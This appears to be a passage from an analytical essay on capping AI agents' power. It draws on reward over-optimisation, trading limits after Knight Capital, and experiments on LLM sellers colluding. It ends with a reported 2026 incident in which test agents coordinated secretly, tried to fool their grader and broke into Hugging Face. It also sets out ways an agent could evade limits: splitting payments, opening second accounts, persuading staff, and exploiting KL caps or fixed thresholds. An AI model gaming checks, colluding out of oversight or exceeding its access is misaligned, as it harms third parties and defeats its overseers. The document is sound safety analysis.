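Each round then repeats the early part of the curve, where the score rises. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, four rounds move the peak from a score of 5 at a distance of 20 to a score of 20 at a distance of 80. This assumes α and β stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment for four rounds with a small language model, again using a gold model in place of people. The proxies improved and over-optimisation shrank. But for most methods the gains diminished after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design. Retraining is therefore worth doing, though it improved results less than the formula's steady gains would suggest.

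The details also show how retraining differs from amending a law. A bank can read an amended statute and comply, but a trained agent may keep habits it learned under the old measure. Agents that carried on from an earlier round often failed to recover from over-optimisation that had already happened. Going back to the original model each time was more reliable but left less room for improvement. Keeping the judgments from every earlier round also worked far better than using only the latest ones, so a new measure should not be built solely around the most recent exploit.

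Adjusting only the penalty weight is quicker, and Overman and Bayati's method does so after every observed violation. However, the overseers that score the actions stay the same. Suppose a more thorough search finds a harmful action that the overseers can barely distinguish from the safe default, and its penalty before weighting is a tenth of the smallest previously given to any harmful action. The weight needed to rule out all harm is then ten times as high. The rising weight may stop the agent from doing useful work long before it reaches that level.

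The other part of the reply is to limit optimisation. Developers often add a KL divergence penalty to the training reward to discourage the model from drifting too far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping, and the model followed the same curve but halted sooner. They cautioned that this result might be sensitive to their settings. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a way of choosing among a model's answers that doesn't always take the one with the highest proxy score. With a well-chosen setting, the true reward reached its peak and then stayed almost flat. In some cases, however, any selection by proxy score lowered the true reward.

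How far optimisation can safely go depends on how much the designer knows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit and tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

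√(min{log M, K}).

The permitted divergence should therefore rise only with the logarithm of the data. A developer who has 1,000 comparisons needs about a million to double it, and doubling it raises the achievable improvement by only about 40 per cent. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the experiments.

For a power penalty, those comparisons would have to be judgments about which of two plans gives an agent more power. People can read two summaries in a minute and say which they prefer, but the power that a plan brings may become clear only much later. The experiments on reward models also used a gold model to find where the true score peaked. The nearest equivalent for power is a set of annotations like MACHIAVELLI's, which covers a fixed collection of stories. Without something better, a designer who wants to stop optimising at the peak cannot tell where it is.

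A limit on divergence is also a weak limit on power. Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter a model's behaviour while adding little KL divergence. Suppose that on one prompt in a thousand a trained agent always takes an action that the original model would have taken once in a million attempts. Its average divergence rises by 0.001 × log 1,000,000, or about 0.014. Picking the best of 1,000 sampled answers, a routine amount of selection in Gao and colleagues' experiments, gives a divergence of about 6. The agent could therefore take over an administrator's account on those rare prompts and stay well within the limit.

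## Knight Capital and the limits built into trading systems

A built-in limit blocks particular acts regardless of the score they would earn, whereas a cap on KL divergence only limits how far training can change a model. Since 2011, US law has required such built-in limits for any broker that can send orders directly to a stock exchange. The broker's software must check each order before sending it and reject any that crosses a threshold.

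### The Market Access Rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets, adopted this requirement in November 2010 as Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. Only registered brokers and dealers can be members of an exchange, but many let customers such as hedge funds trade under the broker's identifier. In an arrangement called naked access, customers' orders went to the exchange without any check. The broker might not know what its customer was trading, and some brokers accepted the customer's assurance that it had its own controls.

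The SEC wanted automatic checks because trading had become too fast for people to supervise. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Neither a court order nor the kind of prior approval used for bank mergers could work at that speed.

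Under the rule, a broker sets a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and its software must reject any order that would exceed them. The software must also catch likely mistakes, such as an order for 2 shares at $2,000 from someone who meant 2,000 shares at $2. One commenter on the draft wanted brokers to count only completed trades and block new orders once those trades passed the limit. The SEC refused, because a fast program can build up a huge exposure before its orders are executed. Brokers therefore count each order when they enter it, though they may discount orders that a reasonable model shows are unlikely to be executed.

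These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may buy the software from another company, but that company must be independent of the customer, and only the broker's staff may adjust the limits. The SEC objected that a customer in charge of the controls "would be policing itself". A broker may delegate some checks to another registered broker that knows the final customer better, but the first broker is still responsible for those checks. Every broker covered by the rule must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

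### What happened on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas, a New Jersey broker, accounted for about ten per cent of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to software that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight sent orders to the market through an automated router called SMARS, which divided each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. The disused software, Power Peg, was still in the router. Power Peg had once contained a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders when the parent order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

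In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no flag that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check the work.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled but did not pass this information to the router.

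In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced over 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and about $3.15 billion in short positions (shares it had sold but did not own). It eventually lost over $460 million on these positions. In a press release, the SEC (2013) gave 4 million as the number of orders, but the settlement order uses that figure for completed trades and puts the number of orders only in the "millions".

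From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up but could not quickly tell where it came from. The router kept trading while the technology team looked for the fault. During the search, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

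### Why Knight's controls did not stop the orders

The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight for about a year, and the firm had several controls in place.

| Control | Why the orders got through |
|---|---|
| Checks before orders reached the router | The router created the excess orders afterwards |
| Cap on prices more than 9.5% away from the best quote | It did not cover orders received before the market opened for the opening auction, which included the 212 |
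| $2 million limit on the account that received the unmatched trades | Knight had not linked it to any automatic control on its overall exposure |
| PMON, a tool for monitoring positions | It showed positions only after execution, sent no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |

Knight lost a lot of money because the account's limit was not linked to the router. On average, its unwanted positions grew by nearly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have taken effect almost immediately. A limit for the whole firm would have been much higher. If it had been $200 million, trading would have stopped after about 80 seconds, or sooner if the check counted orders entered, as the rule requires. If the loss grew in proportion to the positions, it would have been about $14 million by then.

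Knight had missed this weakness in its reviews because it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. In March 2012 its chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that the rule required a statement that the controls did comply.

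### Minutes of trading and fourteen months of enforcement

The SEC announced the settlement on 16 October 2013, 441 days after the incident. Knight agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls and to pay a $12 million penalty, which was 2.6 per cent of its trading loss. The market had reacted much faster, and Knight's shares lost three quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). Its rival Getco helped to rescue it, and the two companies merged in July 2013.

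Becker's calculation does not fit this case, because nobody at Knight chose to send these orders or expected to gain from them. Here a fine can only influence how much a firm spends on preventing errors. Knight already had a good reason to spend that money, since its own loss was 38 times the penalty.

The better argument for the rule is that a firm's own loss does not include the harm to everyone else. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume. Some investors paid too much or sold for too little, though others benefited. A wider crash would have been far worse. The SEC had been particularly worried about one in 2010, after share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes on 6 May. A firm deciding how much to spend on checks has little reason to consider either kind of harm.

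### The rule in 2026

The Market Access Rule was still in the federal code on 8 July 2026, according to the eCFR, the code's online edition. In June the SEC proposed rescinding a different rule, Rule 611, which restricts trading at prices worse than those quoted on another market. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) reports that the proposal also includes conforming amendments to the Market Access Rule, which mentions Rule 611 in an exemption for some brokers that route orders between exchanges. The comment period is 60 days from publication, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Regulation NMS Rules 611 and 610(e)* (2026).

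The rule has effectively ended naked access, according to *Market Access*, a guide from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokers regulate themselves. But FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes firms that still set unreasonable limits, exempt certain types of order, or rely on several separate control systems without considering the total across them. Some also change a customer's limit during the day without approval, or don't make sure it is later restored.

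Enforcement is still slow compared with trading. *Broker-Dealer Settles NYSE Arca And Nasdaq Charges Of Market Access Rule Violations* (Lofchie, 2022) describes a broker that agreed to pay two exchanges $960,000 for failings between 2017 and 2021. These included inadequate controls against erroneous orders, the kind of failing for which the SEC penalised Knight in 2013.

### What this kind of cap needs

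The Market Access Rule uses a built-in limit, one of the four places where a rule about power can sit, and backs it with a legal sanction. Compliance does not have to be part of the trading program's objective, and the program does not even have to contain any information about the limit. The check can reject an order at machine speed, while regulators can take months to decide whether the broker designed the check properly.

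This arrangement depends on software being able to calculate a broker's exposure, mostly by multiplying prices by numbers of shares and adding up the results. Manipulation is harder to recognise because it depends on patterns of trading and sometimes on intent, so the rule leaves surveillance for it until after the trade. Much of an AI agent's power is, like manipulation, hard for software to assess. Software can cap the money an agent spends or the computing time it rents, but it cannot easily calculate how much power the agent gains from an administrator's password or an official's trust.

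Orders also have to pass through a member's connection, because exchanges accept orders only from members. A check there covers every order that reaches the exchange. The draft rule had a gap, since some private trading systems let customers who were not brokers connect directly. The SEC closed it by requiring the operators of those systems to apply the checks.

An overall limit is harder to apply across several gateways. The SEC describes a customer with a $1 million credit limit and access to five exchanges. The broker may allot $200,000 to each exchange, but then it cannot move unused credit from one to another. Similarly, a developer running 1,000 instances of an AI model under a total spending limit of $1 million could allow each only $1,000, unless all of them reported their spending to a shared count. An agent with a web browser and a command line may also have many routes to the outside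 world, and a check on payments will not cover the software it installs.

Knight's router was faulty, but it did not split orders to keep them below a threshold or search for an unprotected server. A capable agent maximising a task reward might use similar methods to get around its limits. If its payment software refuses transfers above $1,000, the agent can send $10,000 in ten parts. A cap on the daily total would prevent that, but the agent might then open a second account.

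Human customers may also try to evade limits, which is one reason the SEC doesn't let them control the checks. Some trading checks are "soft blocks", which an employee can override after a review. FINRA recommends a separate supervisory review of those decisions, but a persuasive agent might still talk an employee into releasing a blocked payment. An agent that maintains its company's software might be able to change the limit without persuading anyone.

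Regulators also need someone to hold responsible. Every order carries the identifier of a broker, which is legally responsible for the order even if a customer's program sent it. There is no general equivalent for actions that AI agents take on the internet. A company that deploys an agent under its own name can be held responsible in the same way, but someone who runs a downloaded model anonymously may be impossible to find.

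### Built-in limits compared with penalties

Knight's failure shows the main advantage of a separate check, which is that it can still work when the trading code fails. The counter that had once stopped Power Peg was part of the trading code, and a change to that code disabled it without anyone noticing. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control could have caught the error without relying on the counter. An internal power penalty has a similar weakness because it relies on the agent's own predictions.

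A built-in limit also holds however much reward is at stake. In the warehouse, a slightly higher reward for route B made the robot take the master key despite the penalty, but a locked cabinet would have kept the key out of reach. A built-in limit is also easier to test, because a broker can send an order above the threshold and see whether the software rejects it. Designers have no similarly simple way to check what a trained agent has learned to avoid.

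One argument for penalties is that they can discourage acts nobody thought to block. Knight had controls at several points, but not where the router sent its orders to the market. A penalty doesn't require a separate check for each act, as long as its formula measures the resulting change in power. It also applies below the threshold at which a limit takes effect.

Speed can make built-in limits cruder too. In the trade publication Markets Media, a commentator named Hildyard asks whether trading checks can be truly effective when competition pushes firms to make them as quick, and therefore as simple, as possible. Simple checks may also reject legitimate orders. Some brokers raised this problem with the SEC over duplicate orders, because they can be hard to tell apart from genuine repeat orders.

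The two methods also give the agent different incentives. The warehouse robot had a reason to keep the penalty because it judged its options by the penalised score. With a built-in limit and no penalty, the robot still values route B at 12 and route A at 10, so it would gain 2 by opening the cabinet. This matters little for a program like Knight's router, which could not look for ways around a check. It is a serious problem for an agent that can search its own software for weaknesses, because any gain in its general ability may also make it better at defeating the limit.

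A designer can use both a power penalty and a built-in limit. The penalty would give the agent less reason to get past the limit, and the limit would still apply when the reward for an act outweighed the penalty. But the two need to measure different things. If the penalty covers only the agent's own spending power and the limit covers only its own account, a helper with a separate account escapes both.

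## Prohibition and sanction tested on AI sellers

The threat of a fine could not have deterred Knight's router, because the router had no goal that a fine would set back. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested rules on language models that did have such a goal. They put the models in charge of simulated firms, told them to maximise profit, and compared three regimes: no rule, a written ban on collusion, and an outside monitor that could fine or suspend a firm. Firms collude when they cooperate to keep prices above the competitive level, which gives them power over buyers that competition law tries to limit.

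### Two firms and two products

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their combined output rises. In this experiment, two firms repeatedly chose how much to make of two products. In one sample prompt, a firm's costs are $40 a unit for product A and $50 for product B. Suppose its rival has the opposite costs, and the price of each product is $100 minus $1 for every unit of it the two firms make.

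| | Both firms make both products | Each makes only its cheaper product |
|---|---|---|
| Units of each product | 36.7 | 30 |
| Price | $63.30 | $70 |
| Each firm's profit per round | $722 | $900 |

The middle column is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, at which neither firm could gain by changing only its own output. In the last column the firms have divided the market, so each is the only seller of one product and earns $178 more per round. Either firm could earn another $100 in a single round by also making ten units of its rival's product, so the division lasts only if each firm expects retaliation or neither tries selling the other's product.

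Firms can reach this point without an agreement. In 2024 Lin and colleagues reported that language models gradually divided a market of this kind over 50 rounds, although they could not communicate and were not told when the game would end. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues based their experiment on that one, using OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and each of the other two, making six pairings. Each pairing played 15 times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime. Before every decision, a model received up to 30 past rounds of prices, quantities and profits, along with its own notes. It could adapt through those notes but was not retrained.

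### How the experiment scored collusion

The researchers looked for market division with two statistics. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures concentration as the sum of the squares of the firms' shares of one product's output. With two firms, it is 0.5 for an equal split and 1 for a monopoly. Specialisation is the spread of a firm's output across the two products, divided by its average output per product. It is 0 if the firm makes equal amounts of both and 1 if it makes only one. They calculated how far each figure exceeded its Cournot–Nash value, as a fraction of that value, and sorted the runs into tiers.

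| Tier | Excess specialisation | Excess concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Zero or less | Zero or less |
| 1, mild | Up to 0.25 | Up to 0.15 |
| 2, moderate | Above 0.25 | Above 0.15 |
| 3, strong | Above 0.75 | Above 0.50 |
| 4, severe | Above 1.50 | Above 0.80 |

From tier 2 upwards, a high enough excess on either measure is enough to place a run in a tier. A run with somewhat lower excesses on both can also reach tier 3 or 4. In the example, complete division raises concentration from 0.54 to 1, an excess of 0.86, and specialisation from 0.27 to 1, an excess of 2.67. Either excess alone would put the run in tier 4.

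The tiers depend on which firm makes which product, not on price. If the two firms in the example fought a price war, the cheaper producer of each product could charge just under $50 and make every sale. Buyers would benefit, but the run would still be classed as tier 4. A high tier is therefore good evidence of collusion only alongside other signs, such as high profits.

### The ban and the sanctions

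Under the written ban, every prompt contained a notice that prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices. The notice mentioned possible monitoring, but there was none, and breaches carried no penalty. The notice also instructed each firm to maximise its own profit, as the main prompt did. The researchers call this the Constitutional regime, but it is unrelated to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method.

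Under the third regime, a program called the Oracle checked the public market data every round for firms that changed output in step, outputs that stayed unusually similar, high concentration and high specialisation. It used fixed thresholds and no language model. A second program, the Controller, then moved firms up or down a ladder of sanctions.

| Status | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Warning | A public notice, with no cost |
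| Fined | 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, rising with repeated breaches, and at least $200 |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds |

A firm that met the recovery conditions for two rounds in a row earned a credit, which it could use to lower its fine by one level. Concentration had to be 0.65 or less. A public file, fixed before the first round, listed every status, penalty and path to recovery, and a permanent log recorded each action.

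The sanctions are meant to deter firms as Becker described, by making the expected fine outweigh the gain from a breach, which is $178 a round in the example. The lowest fine takes 35 per cent of a $900 profit, or $315, so it deters a firm if the probability of a fine is at least about 0.56. At the 100 per cent rate, a probability of 0.2 is enough. The Oracle could detect breaches reliably and easily because it saw every unit the firms produced.

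### What happened in 270 runs

| | No rule | Written ban | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. Fifteen runs of one pairing provide little evidence about other models, so the researchers also ran a test that treated each pairing as a single observation. The p-value was 0.031, the lowest this test can give with six pairings.

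The ban had a small average effect, but the results differed widely between some models. Between two copies of Grok-4 Fast, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but between two copies of GPT-5 Mini it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The ban therefore seems unreliable rather than useless, though each figure comes from only 15 runs and some of the differences may be chance.

The threat of sanctions was seldom enough. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In those runs, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. Some firms still did not respond. A notice from round 25 of one run shows a GPT-5 Mini firm with a fine rate of 100 per cent, $3,028 in penalties so far and no progress towards relief. No run reached tier 0 under any regime.

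### Other explanations for the improvement

Firms under the third regime also received a status notice every round. It gave both firms' standing, the number of clean rounds still needed for relief, and advice to diversify across products. Firms under the ban saw the same fixed text each time. No regime sent the notices without fines, so some of the improvement may have come from the repeated, specific advice. The comparison supports the whole package of monitoring, notices and fines, but it can't show how much the fines alone contributed.

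The Oracle also penalised the two things that the tiers measure. Suppose both firms in the example make 15 units of each product. Each product sells for the monopoly price of $70, and each firm earns $750, more than the $722 it would earn in competition. But concentration is 0.5 and specialisation is 0, so the run counts as tier 0. The Oracle's check for unusually similar outputs might catch this, but the tier would not. Profits fell under the sanctions, which would normally suggest less collusion, but the researchers attribute the fall partly to the fines.

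Even the conditions for relief allowed some division. A concentration of 0.65 would satisfy the recovery threshold, yet in the example it is 21 per cent above the competitive level. A firm that did just enough to escape its fine could therefore still be in tier 2. The researchers acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds. They also list the market's simplicity as a limitation, since it had only two firms, no contracts and no new competitors.

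Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested their own framework, and they chose its settings after trying several versions on the same kind of market. They fixed those settings before collecting the 270 runs they report. However, they did not tune the written ban in a comparable way, so a better-worded ban might have performed better.

### A sanction written as a formula

The theory behind the experiment comes from *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by the same team with the same main title. It borrows a distinction between norms and rules from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. A norm states who must do what and under which conditions, and a rule adds a sanction for breaking it. On this view, training and prompts give an AI system only norms, which it may override when they conflict with its goals. People often follow norms without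 threats, because of conscience, emotion or concern for their reputation. Pierucci and colleagues think AI systems may have no reliable equivalent, so the institutions they propose depend only on explicit sanctions.

The framework represents an institution as a governance graph, a map of the statuses an agent can have and the conditions for moving between them. The simplest version has two statuses, active and suspended, and needs about three settings, but it punishes a minor breach as heavily as a serious one. Adding a warning status raises the number of settings to about nine, and adding fines as well raises it to at least 18. The extra statuses let the penalty match the severity of the breach, but they make the graph harder to calibrate and check. The market experiment used all four statuses, plus a brief one for firms that had earned reinstatement.

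If u(a) is an agent's payoff from action *a* and S(a) is the sanction for it, the payoff under the institution is

u_I(a) = u(a) − S(a).

A sanction that is certain to be applied only has to exceed the most any agent could gain from a breach. A power penalty has the same form, but someone outside the agent calculates the sanction, S, and the agent cannot reduce it by changing its own code.

Pierucci and colleagues claim that compliance then becomes rational whatever the agent's internal dispositions. This is too strong, because fines, like Bostrom's reward tokens, work only on an agent that wants what it stands to lose. The prompt in the experiment made profit the objective, but a model that had acquired a different goal in training might accept the fines to pursue that goal.

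### A penalty in the learning rule

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, built the penalty into the agent itself. Their agents were Q-learning programs, which are much simpler than language models. Each program keeps a table of the profit expected from each price it might charge, given the prices in the previous round, and after every round it adjusts the relevant entry towards the result. Two of these programs ran rival platforms, such as ride-hailing services, that charged one price to buyers and another to sellers.

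The researchers measured collusion by profit:

collusion level = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (collusive profit − competitive profit).

The level is 0 when profits equal those under competition and 1 when they equal those of a single monopolist. If those two profits were 100 and 200, a level of 0.7 would mean a profit of 170. Without a penalty, the programs reached about 0.3 when users did not care who else was on their platform and more than 0.7 when users benefited strongly from one another's presence.

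The penalty reduced the profit figure from which each program learned by

ρ · [max(p_b − p̄_b, 0) + max(p_s − p̄_s, 0)].

Here p_b and p_s are the platform's prices to buyers and sellers, p̄_b and p̄_s are the averages across both platforms, and ρ is the penalty weight, like λ in AUP. In the two markets Chica and colleagues tested, the collusion level fell from above 0.7 to about 0.3 at weights of roughly 0.2 and 0.3. Heavier weights reduced it further, in extreme cases below zero, meaning that the platforms earned less than they would have in competition. The researchers do not recommend weights that heavy. They add that the right weight depends on the market, so a regulator would need to know the market well to choose one.

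The formula does not penalize platforms that charge the same price, however high. If one platform charges 10 and the other 8, the average is 9, and the first incurs a penalty of ρ. If both charge 10, neither incurs a penalty, even if 10 is the full monopoly price. The penalty probably works by penalizing whichever program raises its price first, since two programs that experiment independently will seldom raise their prices at the same time. Agents that can raise prices together could avoid it entirely. The experiment is therefore good evidence that simple learners respond to a penalty in their learning rule, but it gives little reason to think this formula would detect collusion between more capable ones.

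These programs also learn very slowly. Each simulation ran for 500 million rounds, which would take nearly 16 years at one price change per second. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) calls such learning impractical in a live market and trains its programs in a simulated one. One program learned to charge the monopoly price of 4, drop to the competitive price of 1 if its rival undercut it, and return to 4 once both had charged 1. A firm that used a program trained this way would be relying on what the program had learned from the penalty during training.

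### Why the two results are compatible

A rule given to the agents failed in one experiment and worked in the other, but the two rules were of different kinds. The written ban was an instruction, not a term in an objective or a training reward, and it left the firms' profits unchanged. A model that divided the market still earned $900 instead of $722, and its prompt still set profit as the goal. The fines reduced profit, and the penalty of Chica and colleagues reduced the number from which their programs learned, so in both successful cases collusion brought the agent less of what it was pursuing.

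The ban's failure is therefore not evidence against internal penalties. The two studies also do not show whether an outside sanction or an internal penalty works better, because they used different markets, agents and measures of collusion. Neither trained a language-model seller with a penalty on collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest something close to this for future work, using the Oracle's cases and the fines as the reward for further training. Training would then directly optimise against the Oracle's thresholds, with the risks that Gao and colleagues found for reward models.

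Both methods also need an outside enforcer. Chica and colleagues write that their penalty can be effective only if regulators enforce it. A firm has little reason to adopt it voluntarily, because it lowers the firm's potential profits from colluding. A penalty inside the AI seller's objective would therefore depend on a legal cap on the firm that owns the seller.

Current competition law may not cover these sellers. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that collusion under US law requires an agreement between several parties. It also proves that high prices can persist among Q-learning firms that have no agreement and never punish each other for undercutting. A bill that Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2024 would have prohibited pricing algorithms that use competitors' non-public data. As Chica and colleagues point out, their programs learned to collude from public prices alone,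 so the bill would not have covered them.

*Learning to Charge More* describes research finding that programs that learn only from the prices they actually charge can keep prices close to the monopoly level, while programs that also calculate what other prices would have earned behave competitively. So a designer may be able to reduce collusion without a penalty by changing how a program learns, at least in simple sellers.

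### Which tools against cartels carry over

Human institutions have more tools against collusion than bans and fines. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort these tools into five groups and look for an equivalent of each for AI agents. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiments of its own.

| Human tool | Equivalent for AI agents | A difficulty they identify |
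|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Lower rewards, loss of tools, exclusion from the market | Agents can change identity |
| Leniency for the first to confess | Immunity for the first agent to report | Agents may collude without any awareness of it |
| Monitoring and audits | Logs of messages, actions and memory | Similar models may act alike without coordinating |
| Market design | Secret bids, delayed or partial information | The same limits can hinder useful cooperation |
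| Governance | Independent overseers, staged deployment, human shutdown | People cannot review millions of interactions |

Monitoring may carry over best to AI sellers, because software can record far more of an agent's conduct than an investigator can learn about a secret meeting between firms. Leniency looks much weaker. When the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. A Q-learning seller has no such knowledge to report, because its table contains only estimates of profit. Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect the reward.

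One recommendation is to mix models from different developers, since copies of one model may settle on the same strategy. The market experiment does not support this. Without any rule, the mean tier was about 3.2 for the mixed pairings and 3.0 for the pairings of identical models. Mixing models may still help in markets with more than two sellers.

Idowu and colleagues observe that agents can change strategy in minutes, while regulators may need years to rewrite a rule. The Oracle kept up because it applied thresholds chosen in advance. If the models had found a way around those thresholds, a person would have had to notice the workaround and revise the thresholds. Rules could also adjust automatically, but then it is unclear who would be accountable for the changes.

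### Finding the agent and keeping hold of it

Idowu and colleagues use the term "attribution problem" for the difficulty of tracing a collusive outcome to its cause. Investigators can trace a human cartel to particular people and decisions, but with AI agents it may be impossible to tell which part of a network or its training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents intended it. Responsibility might lie with the developer of the model, the company that adapted it or the platform where the agents met.

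The market experiment avoided the attribution problem by penalising firms for observable output, whatever the cause. This makes enforcement much easier, but it can penalise a firm that has done nothing wrong. If one firm stops making product B because the costs are too high, its rival becomes the only seller and the concentration of B rises to 1. To excuse the rival, a regulator would have to determine why the market had divided, and so would face the attribution problem again.

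Copying causes a separate difficulty. Idowu and colleagues describe a developer who, after Model A incurs a sanction, changes its parameters by one per cent and releases it as Model A.1, with a clean record. No firm in the market experiment could do this. If a firm facing a fine of 100 per cent could have returned under a new name, it would have owed nothing until it had received another warning. A firm that changed its name after each warning might never have paid a fine.

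Copying a Q-learning program does not remove a penalty in the same way, because the copy inherits what the original learned. But under the formula of Chica and colleagues, a company can shift the penalty away from its main platform by opening a second, more expensive one. Suppose the rival charges 8, the company's main platform charges 10, and its new platform charges 14. The average is now about 10.7, so the main platform no longer incurs a penalty. The whole penalty falls on the second platform, which may exist only to raise the average.

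A market regulator could count every version and copy of an agent together and sanction the owner, as bank regulators do with affiliates, provided that each agent has an owner it can identify.

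## The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The public didn't know whose agents they were until several days later, when OpenAI announced that they were its own and had escaped from a test. California sued OpenAI in November.

### How isolated agents came to work together

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit flaws in software. An agent passes by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some of these may have had no solution.

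*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that on 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a place to leave messages that other agents could read. More than 50 agents joined it within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce correct flags without solving their tasks. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flags, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so this work could not have improved any agent's score.

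As part of the same search, the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for records that would show how the scoring worked. About 700 agents took part, and they got in on 11 July. They ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data and credentials. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to this test or a similar one.

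Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and carried on because it might lead to a solution. Another held back until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then treated that message as permission. Others refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

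Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. Their counts are estimates because they relied heavily on AI models, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI's account agrees with theirs but drew partly on their work, so Hugging Face's reconstruction from its own systems is a more independent check.

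### From disclosure to a lawsuit

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". The company had already reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own network on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI made this public on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

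OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July the security team responded to a related fault, but its leaders did not know about the messages. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was already monitoring much of its other work, but not this test.

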